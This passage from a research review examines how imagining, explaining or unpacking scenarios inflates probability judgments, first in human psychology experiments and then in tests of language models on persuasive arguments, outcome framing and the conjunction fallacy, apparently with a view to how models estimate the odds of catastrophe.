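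A third experiment tested whether the bias depends on which facts people remember. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students information about two fictional high-school football teams. Some students explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team. The facts they recalled still favoured that team, but their predictions no longer did, so selective memory for supporting facts can't be the whole explanation. Hirt and Markman suggest that people judge by how easily they can construct scenarios, which is another version of the idea that ease affects judgement. The result also fits Koehler's account, if the second task makes people set aside the assumption they adopted for the first, and neither account is clearly better supported.

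For a catastrophe, the natural alternative to explain is that the disaster doesn't happen. That outcome is highly plausible, so explaining it should remove the bias if models respond as the baseball fans did. But Koriat and colleagues found that the inflated predictions in their experiments persisted despite attempts to make people consider alternatives. They also cite an experiment by Hoch (1984) in which people listed reasons for and against a future event, and whichever side they considered first had more influence. Hirt and Markman, however, found no effect of order. If Hoch's result applied to models, a model that described the disaster first might still give too high a probability, even after giving the other side equal space.

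### Imagining the same thing repeatedly

A long chain of thought can return to the same story several times. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) studied this kind of repetition in 30 students. Each student imagined 30 positive, 30 negative and 30 neutral future events, each based on a random combination of people, places and objects from the student's own life. The next day, the students imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, for 12.5 seconds each time, and rated how plausible each event was from 1 to 5.

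De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, used nearly the same procedure for events that had already happened. Their students imagined alternative versions of their own memories, such as a credit card working when it had in fact failed. The researchers analysed data from 30 students and found that repetition made the imagined events seem less plausible:

| Imagined event | Plausibility after one repetition | Plausibility after four |
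|---|---|---|
| Future, positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Future, negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past, changed for the better | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past, changed for the worse | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past, changed neutrally | 3.93 | 3.86 |

The small rise in plausibility ratings for neutral future events could easily be due to chance. The rises for emotional events were clearer, and the largest, half a point, was for negative events, which would include a catastrophe. But students whose ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), and it isn't obvious what would correspond to arousal in a language model.

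One can also read the rise for emotional events as students losing their initial doubts about them. After one repetition, students rated positive and negative events as less plausible than neutral ones, but after four they rated all three kinds about the same. Their doubts about negative events had some basis, since students whom Szpunar and Schacter asked expected only 18% of their daily experiences over the next five years to be negative and 44% to be neutral. Repetition seems to have made the students overlook that difference. Students were also rating single detailed events, so the ratings are closer to the probability of one story than to the probability of a catastrophe by any route.

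De Brigard and colleagues' result is hard to explain by ease of imagining alone. Repetition made the alternative pasts easier to imagine and more detailed, as it had with future events, but it also made them less plausible. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an alternative past with what really happened, and notice the differences more with each repetition. Future events can't be compared in this way. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) instead say that repetition makes an alternative past seem less novel, and therefore less plausible. The original ratings don't support this, because novelty did not change with repetition, although the analysis had left out events that students rated as clearly not novel.

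A model asked about a future catastrophe is like the students who imagined the future. It could still compare an imagined solar storm with real ones by asking why the storms on record did not end humanity. If De Brigard and colleagues' explanation is right, going over the details of the disaster with those storms in mind might make it seem less plausible.

### Very small probabilities

None of these experiments compared the probabilities people gave, with and without a story, for an event with less than a 1% chance of happening. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility instead of likelihood because they expected likelihood ratings for new, specific events to bunch together at the bottom of the scale. Koriat and colleagues included word pairs that nobody had produced in the reference data, and students estimated on average that 8.4% of people would produce them. Some of that error was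 unavoidable because nobody can guess below zero, so any mistake raises the average. The result still shows that people can state probabilities several percentage points too high for something that almost never happens, even without elaborating on it.

Hirt and Markman's Marlins group came closest to explaining a truly unlikely outcome. Fans who explained how the Marlins could finish first predicted an average rank of 6.89 out of 7 for the team, slightly worse than the control group's 6.75. By this measure, explaining a Marlins win did not make it seem more likely. But a rank is too coarse to show a change from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and these fans had already explained an Expos win.

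Experiments with mock jurors used much smaller probabilities. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, Koehler and Macchi (2004) gave people written accounts of a murder case in which the defendant's DNA matched evidence from the crime scene. (This is Jonathan Koehler, not the Koehler who wrote the 1991 review.) The defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when the account made it easy to imagine others who would also match.

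Koehler and Macchi (2009), in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"*, explain how the first experiment worked. Every juror read that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 100,000. For some, this was worded as the chance that the suspect would match if the blood was not his, and for others as the share of people in the town who would match without being the source. The town had either 500 or 5 million inhabitants. About 50 other people would be expected to match in the larger town, so jurors who read about the townspeople had plenty of examples to imagine. They had none in the smaller town, where the expected number was 0.005. Jurors who read only about the suspect had no reason to think of anyone else, however large the town was.

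Imagining those other people probably improved the jurors' reasoning. Suppose that, before the DNA test, every inhabitant of the larger town was equally likely to have left the blood. The suspect is one of about 51 people who match, so the probability that the blood is his is about 2%. Any other evidence against him would raise it. In the town of 500, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Jurors who questioned the match in the larger town had therefore noticed something important. But it was irrational for the wording to make a difference, since jurors in the same town could have worked out the same number of matching people from either description.

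Koehler and Macchi's experiments used rates from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a billion, a range that includes the probabilities in the solar-storm example. The experimenters gave jurors these rates, rather than asking for estimates, and measured how seriously they took the possibility of a coincidence. A model might similarly keep its estimate at 1 in 10 million but act as though the danger were greater. That would not count as self-inflation, because the stated probability would not have changed, and a study that recorded only the final number would not detect it.

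Researchers disagree about what makes a rare event easy to imagine. Newell, Mitchell and Hayes (2007), in *Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries*, tested people's reactions to unlikely outcomes such as a lottery win or a scar from laser surgery. They found that expressing the chance as a frequency, such as 20 out of 2,000, made a clear difference. They found only limited support for Koehler and Macchi's theory that people's reactions depend on whether the description brings examples to mind. Koehler and Macchi replied that the experiments had directed attention to a single ticket or patient, and that their theory predicts no examples will come to mind in that case. They added that the 1% chances were probably too high, because many people can readily imagine something that happens one time in a hundred. Newell and colleagues answered in *Missing the target* (2009) that their experiments did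 address the theory's central claim, and that the idea of a "target" needed clarifying. They had mainly measured whether people would take an action such as buying a ticket, so the dispute is about how people respond to a small probability they are given.

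## Detailed descriptions and scenario exercises with people

In the experiments on imagining and explaining, people made up their own stories. In other studies, researchers wrote the details into the question or led people through a list of possible futures. Some of these other studies involved probabilities below 1%. These other studies help distinguish two kinds of elaboration: adding conditions to one story of a disaster, and listing more ways it could happen.

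### Adding a cause to a forecast

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes two experiments from 1982. In April, 245 undergraduates judged the probability of events that might happen the following year. For one question, half of them considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. In July, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group judged the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension.

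| Event in 1983 | Cause attached for the other group | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

By the conjunction rule, the last column should never exceed the one before it. The figures are geometric means, which average the logarithms of the answers and so suit small probabilities. For the break in relations, the version with a cause got a probability 3.4 times as high as the version without one. The true error was probably larger, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. If half of all possible breaks involved an invasion, the version with a cause should have been half as probable as the break alone, and the ratio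 between the forecasters' answers was almost seven times too high.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A break in relations seems fairly likely after an invasion of Poland. People anchor on that estimate and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that no invasion takes place.

The lower estimate could also have been the mistaken one. Forecasters who read only about the break may not have thought of Poland, where the government had declared martial law in December 1981, and so may have missed a real route to a crisis. Each forecaster could then have been consistent, with the two groups considering different possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman's other results partly fit this reading. They found that mentioning a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability when it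 is plausible but doesn't come to mind unprompted. They suspect the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices.

None of these people judged the plain event after reading the detailed version, so the experiment can't show whether the added cause would have raised their estimate for the event itself. The lowest of the nine answer options was "less than .01%", so the experiment also couldn't have detected a rise in someone's estimate for a remote catastrophe from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000.

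### Whether people misread the question

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, but 85% chose it.

These students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having people rate each statement separately, and 82% of 119 people still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they changed the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, the share fell to 57% of 75 people. So this misreading may explain some of the errors, but not most. It also matters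 little for the forecasting questions, because the people who judged the plain event never saw the detailed version and had no reason to think the plain event excluded it.

People might also read "an invasion and a break" as "a break, if there is an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking what percentage of men in a health survey were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Those who overrated the combination put it at 45% on average. A separate group was asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and said 59%. The two figures should have been about the same if the first group had been answering the second question.

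Some people might take "probable" to mean "plausible". To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman used a bet worded without "and" or "probable". They would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and a player would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen appeared. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green at the start, so the longer one could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colours looked more like what the die would produce.

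*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* (Collins) describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's data partly support him. In the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage to the combination than to heart attacks alone, but only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fit each description. However, *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews later work that found little or no difference between frequency and probability ratings and traced the earlier benefit to other changes in the questions. Frequencies are also harder to use for human extinction, since there is no group of past cases to picture.

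A causal link between the details seems to matter a great deal. When students were asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% chose the combination. Only 29% did when the heart attack and the age described two different men. In the studies that Busemeyer and colleagues review, large average errors mostly occurred when a likely detail accompanied an unlikely one. In one set of experiments, people rated a likely detail at 77%, an unlikely one at 23%, and the two together at 38%. They rated two unlikely details at 28% and 19%, and those together at 18%. A list of unrelated improbable steps might therefore not mislead people much about a catastrophe. But the steps in a disaster story are causally linked, as the invasion of Poland was to the break in relations.

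One version of the Linda problem comes closer to measuring self-inflation, because it shows a change in the judged probability of the event itself. Three groups rated a statement about Linda on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bank teller | 3.3 |
| Bank teller, whether or not active in the feminist movement | 3.9 |
| Bank teller and active in the feminist movement | 4.5 |

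The first two statements describe the same event, but mentioning feminism raised its rating. A language model that mentions a vivid route to disaster and then says the disaster need not happen that way might make the same mistake. But the increase was modest, and some people may have taken the mention as a hint because it came from the researchers.

### How the parts come to exceed the whole

Listing the ways an event could happen, called unpacking, also tends to raise its judged probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who also wrote the 1991 review of explanation experiments, proposed a theory of this in *Support Theory* (1994). It treats probability as something people attach to a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula

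P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where A and B are descriptions of two possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and s is the support for each, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The theory adds that a general description usually gets less support than an explicit list of its parts, and that the list gets no more than the parts do when people judge them separately.

For example, suppose someone divides human extinction this century into pandemic, nuclear war and all other routes. Each of the three gets a support of 1 when the person considers it separately. When the person considers extinction as a whole, the routes don't all come fully to mind, so extinction gets a support of only 1.5, against 98.5 for survival. The judged probability of extinction is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 98.5), or 1.5%. When the person judges the pandemic alone, the alternative is survival, with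 98.5, plus the other two routes, which the person barely considers and which add only 0.5. The pandemic gets 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and so does each of the other routes when judged the same way. The three probabilities add up to 3%, twice the judged probability of extinction as a whole.

This doesn't show which figure is better, since the person may have forgotten some routes at first or already allowed for them. When the possibilities cover every case, their probabilities must total 100%, so researchers can be sure that any other total is wrong. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that certain students were all majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and asked for the probability of each major. Only 7 people gave totals of 100% or less.

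The totals were higher when a student had taken a course that fitted all four majors well, such as statistics, than when the course fitted them badly, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They suggest it arises because people neglect the alternatives more when the possibility they are judging has strong support. In their formula, people count only a fraction w = 1 − b × s(A) of the support for the alternatives to A, where s(A) is the support for A and b is a positive constant. If b is 0.1 and each of the four majors has a support of 1, then w is 0.9, each major gets 1 / (1 + 2.7), or 27%, and the total is 108%. If better evidence raises every major's support to 5, then w falls to 0.5, each major gets 5 / (5 + 7.5), or 40%, and the total rises to 160%, even though the evidence favours no major over the others.

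If language models work the same way, a chain of thought could raise a model's estimate of the probability of a disaster by adding facts that are equally consistent with survival, such as the long time it takes to replace electrical transformers.

Unpacking an event can also lower people's estimates of its probability. Busemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that this happens when the description splits the event into one unlikely case and a remainder. So a model that begins with a far-fetched route to catastrophe and then adds "or some other way" might lower its estimate.

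### Political experts who explored many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested unpacking on experts during a forecasting project that ran for almost 20 years, described in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes were generally the better forecasters.

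Tetlock's scenario exercise covered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the Canadian exercise replaced a simple question about break-up with many branches, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The experts gave each branch a probability. Their answers to the simple question had added up to 100%, but the probabilities for the branches added up to 158% on average and 209% for foxes. A review for Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most susceptible to this effect.

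Specialist knowledge therefore offered no protection here, though it seemed to protect the baseball fans in Hirt and Markman's study. Specialists may think of more supporting detail for each branch. Hedgehogs, by contrast, tended to dismiss odd possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts with strong theoretical commitments and a preference for firm explanations were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way.

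Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% may not restore the original estimates. According to Collins, such exercises commonly end with this step, but the foxes' adjusted answers tended to differ from their original ones, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 10% chance of break-up and a 90% chance of unity, and branching raises these to 60% and 98%. Dividing both by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% but gives 38% and 62%. The probability of break-up has almost quadrupled because branching raised the two probabilities by different proportions.

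The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than the excess totals. Canada stayed together, so anything that raised the probability of a break-up was bound to reduce accuracy, and two topics are too few to show that scenario exercises usually make forecasts worse. The totals would have been wrong even if Canada had broken up. However, they concern events that experts considered realistic, and Tetlock's exercise gave the experts the branches instead of letting them invent their own.

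### When several scenarios widen a range

Consultants use scenarios to make planners less sure of a single forecast. Schoemaker (1993) and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that considering several scenarios can make people more uncertain about a quantity instead of pushing their forecasts towards one outcome. The ranges people estimate are often too narrow, so the added uncertainty can be an improvement.

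For a catastrophe, though, a wider range can raise the probability. Suppose a model's uncertainty about the worst solar storm of the next year follows a bell curve, and only a storm at least four standard deviations above its best estimate would be catastrophic. The chance of that is about 1 in 32,000. If thinking through several scenarios leaves the best estimate unchanged but makes the standard deviation 50% larger, the chance becomes about 1 in 260, roughly 120 times higher, even if the model found no scenario especially convincing. So a researcher who sees a small probability rise sharply can't assume that a frightening story caused it. Whether the rise is an error depends on whether the original range was too narrow.

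Training in how to use scenarios may help. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training included an instruction to make the probabilities of the options add up to 100%, which would at least have exposed the error in Tetlock's exercise.

### What random error can explain

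Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow probability theory but make random errors along the way, and that these errors alone can push small probabilities upwards. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting how many remembered episodes contain it. Each episode has a chance *d* of being misread, in either direction. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

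P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and a person misclassifies 5% of episodes, whether or not they contain the event. Of 1,000 episodes, 10 contain the event, and the person correctly counts 9.5 of them on average. The person also mistakenly counts an average of 49.5 of the 990 episodes without it. The total is 59, so the average estimate is 5.9%. The estimate is too high because, when an event is rare, there are many more episodes to count by mistake than to miss.

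| True probability | Average estimate, 5% error | Average estimate, 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.0% | 0.1% |

When an event is rare, the average estimate can't fall below the error rate. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make the average estimate for a 1-in-10-million event about 10,000 times too high. The model assumes that people count remembered events, so it doesn't literally apply to human extinction, but Costello and Watts stress that the noise could come from other sources.

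Random error also makes the estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole, even if none of the parts is vivid, because each estimate has its own error. With *n* separate parts and an error rate of *d*, the sum exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1) × d on average. For example, if an event has a true probability of 1% and ten equally likely routes, a 5% error rate gives an average estimate of 5.9% for the event and 50.9% for the ten routes together.

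The same arithmetic might account for Tetlock's totals. For possibilities that cover every case, the model predicts an average total of 1 + (n − 2) × d. With 14 branches (n) and a 5% error rate (d), that gives 160%, close to the 158% he found. Foxes would need an error rate of about 9% to reach 209%, and the model doesn't explain why their rate would be so much higher than other experts'. Tetlock's own explanation is that vivid images and plausible plots make people lose sight of other possibilities, which fits foxes' openness to unusual scenarios.

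Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. In their model, each of the four estimates contains the same amount of error *d*. Two estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the average should still be zero. In two experiments, people's answers averaged very close to zero even though the individual estimates were biased. Separate rules of thumb would be unlikely to produce biases that cancel this closely.

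Costello and Watts say random errors can also explain the conjunction fallacy, since they will sometimes lead people to rate a story above the broader event that includes it. But if the error rate is the same for both, this should happen in no more than half of all comparisons, and the story's average should not exceed the event's. The first limit is broken by the 82% of people who rated the feminist bank teller higher, and the second by the forecasters' averages of 0.47% for the story and 0.14% for the event. More complicated descriptions might produce more errors, which could reverse the averages for rare events. But the fallacy became half as common when the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, and complexity wouldn't readily explain that because the description was no simpler.

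A constant error rate also doesn't explain the enhancement effect. Koehler and colleagues always asked about four majors, so the model predicts the same total for every course, which is 110% if the error rate is 5%. But the totals rose when the evidence fitted all the majors better. The model also predicts no difference between "bank teller" and "bank teller, whether or not active in the feminist movement", because the same episodes count towards both. The description itself must have some effect to explain these findings, but apparent fit or a causal link could produce that effect without vivid imagery.

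Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so long reasoning could raise small probabilities by adding random error. Averaging many answers would not remove the rise, because errors near zero are mostly upward. If random error were the cause, the estimate should also rise in control runs where the model describes how the disaster fails to happen.

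## Experiments that add a story or an argument to a model's prompt

These experiments are easier to run on language models than on people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without an added story, and the model won't remember the other version. Someone else supplies the story, so a rise in the model's estimate is not self-inflation. The experiments measure how much elaboration in a prompt can change a model's estimate. They can't show whether a model would write such elaboration unprompted or give its own words the same weight.

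### Arguments for implausible answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 models respond to arguments about everyday situations. They took 100 common-sense questions from two collections and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for every answer and another against it. The models then rated each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Each model rated every answer after seeing no argument, only the argument for it, only the argument against it, and both, which produced 13,600 ratings. People rated the same answers under the same conditions.

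One question is about what Aubrey, a police officer, will want to do next after pulling a driver over for speeding. GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer, "run away from the driver", by saying that the situation might escalate into a dangerous confrontation, although nothing in the question suggests one. Palta and colleagues point out that such arguments contain no new evidence. The arguments describe circumstances that, if real, would make the answer more likely. A model does the same when it imagines how a solar storm could end humanity.

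These are the average ratings of the wrong answers across the two collections:

| Raters | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.38 | 2.84 | 1.91 | 2.32 |
| OpenAI models | 2.25 | 3.21 | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| Other models | 2.42 | 3.29 | 1.97 | 2.68 |

An argument in favour raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on the collection and the group of models, about twice as much as it raised people's ratings. The typical wrong answer's rating rose from a little above "technically possible" to a little above "plausible".

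Models that read both arguments still rated the wrong answers 0.16 to 0.30 points higher than models that read neither, and their ratings of the correct answers fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Reading both sides pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale, which for an unlikely event means a higher rating. A model that gives equal space to how a catastrophe could happen and why it wouldn't may therefore end with a higher estimate than it started with, even if its reasoning looks balanced. People in this study were less prone to this, and their ratings of wrong answers stayed about the same after they read both arguments. Similarly, the baseball fans in Hirt and Markman's study lost their bias after explaining why a second plausible team might win.

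The ends of the scale may explain some of the pull. A rating of 2.3 can rise by 2.7 points but fall by only 1.3, so equally strong arguments for raising and lowering it may move it by different amounts. Probabilities near zero have the same problem when a reasoner thinks in percentage points instead of odds.

The set-up probably made the arguments more effective. The researchers asked the models to rate each answer "taking into consideration the rationale given", so some of the rise may come from following that instruction. They had also told GPT-4o to defend its assigned side "no matter what", but did not tell the models that rated the answers. With that information, the models could have discounted the existence of an argument, since GPT-4o had written one for every answer, including implausible ones. The researchers also limited responses to 50 tokens, which left little room to look for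 flaws. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may be harder to sway.

A model writes its own chain of thought, so long reasoning might sway it more if it finds its own text especially convincing. Palta and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's models might favour arguments written by GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model. But arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings almost as much in other developers' models, so favouritism can explain only a little of the rise. The results don't show separately how GPT-4o responded to its own arguments.

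Longer arguments did not have noticeably more effect than shorter ones. GPT-4o had to keep every argument to two sentences, so this result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

The ratings can't be converted into probabilities either. "Technically possible" covers both the first and the last estimate in the solar-storm example.

### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked for probabilities directly. They wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, product launches and exercise routines. For each one they asked a model how likely the good outcome was and, in a separate query, how likely the bad outcome was. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their score for a pair of answers is

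skew = *s*⁺ − (100 − *s*⁻),

where *s*⁺ is the percentage for the good outcome and *s*⁻ the percentage for the bad one. They call a model with a positive average optimistic and one with a negative average pessimistic. By this measure 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 to +16.6. The two pessimistic ones were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

These labels are misleading because the formula simplifies to *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ − 100, which doesn't change if the good and bad outcomes are swapped. A model that gave every startup a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, while one that gave 60% to both would score +20. A positive score means that a model tends to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome it is asked about. In a set of trial runs, GPT-5.4, one of the "optimistic" models, gave good outcomes an average probability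 of 54.2% and bad outcomes 55.5%.

Koriat and colleagues found that naming an outcome in a question makes people overestimate its probability, and most of these models seem to do something similar. Random error of the kind Costello and Watts describe wouldn't explain this, because under their model the estimates for two outcomes that cover every case add up to 100% on average. A written story doesn't explain it either, since the models had to give the number first and a one- or two-sentence reason afterwards. If the same pattern holds for remote events, asking most models for the probability of extinction would produce a higher figure than asking for the probability of survival and subtracting it from 100%. Researchers could check this by asking both questions.

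Training can change the tendency. Cho and Koshiyama compared models from several families before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The totals fell after this training in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose in all four pairs of Llama models.

The skew vanished when a scenario stated the probability. On 15 questions that gave a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, or described a simple game of chance, the models' answers to each pair added to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears when a model has to construct a probability instead of reading it from the question. That seems right, but the test was easy because it did not add a vivid story to see whether the models would stick to a stated base rate. Nobody has a comparable base rate for human extinction.

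### When an added sentence should change the answer

Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence to their scenarios and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for new estimates. A favourable sentence raised the estimated probability of success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10.

Much of this shift may be reasonable, although the term "narrative susceptibility" implies a weakness. One of the favourable sentences about a startup is "The founder has 10 years of industry experience", which is relevant. A rise from 50% to 64% multiplies the odds by about 1.8. That is justified if such experience is 1.8 times as common among founders of startups that succeed as among founders of those that fail. The same multiplier would raise a probability of 1 in 10 million to only 1.8 in 10 million.

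The rises were larger than the falls, which isn't necessarily an error either. Suppose a model will be given one of two sentences, one that would raise its estimate by 14 points and one that would lower it by 8.5. If the model assigns a probability of about 38% to getting the sentence that raises its estimate, the expected change is zero, as the martingale property requires.

The shift would be a mistake if the founder's experience were hypothetical, or if the model had invented it while reasoning. Cho and Koshiyama tested neither case. A useful follow-up would present the same sentence as a fact, as a hypothetical and as the model's own invention. If the shift were equally large in all three cases, the model would be treating imagined details as evidence.

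An experiment with dice gives a clearer example of an improper shift. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that makes fast decisions for other software and returns choices and probabilities instead of text. The researchers mentioned the sum of two dice, then described a shoplifting case and asked for a prison sentence between 3 and 9 months. The average sentence was 6.34 months when the sum was 2 and 6.81 when it was 12.

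The dice had nothing to do with the crime, so that difference can't be a response to information. But raising the sum from 3 to 9 added only 0.3 months to Jev's sentence, compared with 2.5 months in an earlier study of legal professionals. The dice also gave the model a number without a story. Disaster stories often contain numbers, such as how many transformers fail or how many people starve, and these might shift an estimate in the same way, though nobody has tested that here.

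### A warning about bias

Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate positive outcomes and underestimate negative ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0% (rounded). They describe this as removing about a third of the model's skew of +10.0.

That comparison is doubtful. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise them for bad ones, which could leave the total for each pair unchanged. The general fall in GPT-5.4's estimates suggests that it simply became less inclined to give high numbers. The warning might even be harmful in a question about extinction, because it implies that the model's estimates for bad outcomes are too low. It would be more relevant to warn the model that a detailed story is not evidence, but this experiment doesn't show whether that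 would help.

Cho and Koshiyama designed their scenarios so that reasonable estimates would lie between 20% and 80%. The effects of an added sentence and of the warning may therefore not carry over to a probability of 1 in 10 million.

### Whether models still commit the conjunction fallacy

Most people broke the conjunction rule in Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, but some models now rarely break it. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on ten sets of statements. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 5% of cases, and Mistral Large did so in 10%.

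The same models had more trouble combining several pieces of evidence. In another test, the researchers strengthened the evidence for an outcome in steps, so the estimates should have moved steadily in one direction, but between 28% and 33% of the English comparisons went the wrong way. A model that respects the conjunction rule may therefore still misjudge details as they accumulate, which they do in a chain of thought about a disaster.

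Correct answers to famous problems can also come from memory. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 a worked example before giving it a new conjunction problem. GPT-4 solved the problem when the example was about Linda, but failed when they changed her name to Bob. Other researchers had found conjunction errors in the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now far out of date, but later ones have shown similar weaknesses.

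Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious. In their version of the Linda problem, they stated that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second must be more likely, because it is given as a fact. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose the bank teller and cited the conjunction rule.

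This was the opposite of the conjunction fallacy, since o1 applied the conjunction rule where there was no conjunction. Across all the puzzles, o1 solved 87% of the originals but only 60% of the easy versions, and the newer o3 solved 88% and 74%. The models did better when Malek and colleagues kept the logic of the easy versions but changed the setting, so the familiar wording caused some of the failures. A model that states the conjunction rule while reasoning about a catastrophe may therefore be repeating a textbook passage instead of checking its own numbers.

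Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a much newer model than o1, 500 times each on the original problem and an edited version. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right every time on the original. On the edited version it made the usual error of judging the combination more likely all 500 times, and it assigned an average probability of only 2% to 3% to the correct answer.

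The researchers next wrote 30 more conjunction problems, varying the subject, the wording, the language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev chose the wrong answer in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven of the problems and always wrong on nine. On average, it was right 40% of the time when the combination was listed first and 52% when it was listed second. In two problems, swapping the answers changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The details of a story can't explain this sensitivity to order, so some of Jev's errors have a more ordinary cause.

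Jev's results don't necessarily conflict with the low error rates in OptimismBench, because the models, problems and answer formats differed. Jev is also a poor guide to reasoning models, because it writes no chain of thought in which it could notice a mistake. Its results are more relevant to a model's first impression of a disaster story, which later reasoning may or may not correct.

A test that records only a model's choice can also miss a change in its probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, describing the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In the original version of the problem, Jev chose the gamble in none of its responses with the gains wording and in 3% with the losses wording, but the probability it assigned to the gamble rose by an average of 34 percentage points. Similarly, a model could keep answering "no" when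 asked whether a storm will end humanity while its probability of "yes" rises a great deal.

A model that answers every conjunction problem correctly could still talk itself into higher probabilities, because it can correctly rate a story as less likely than the event and still raise its estimate for the event.

### Reasoning and the meaning of "some" and "or"

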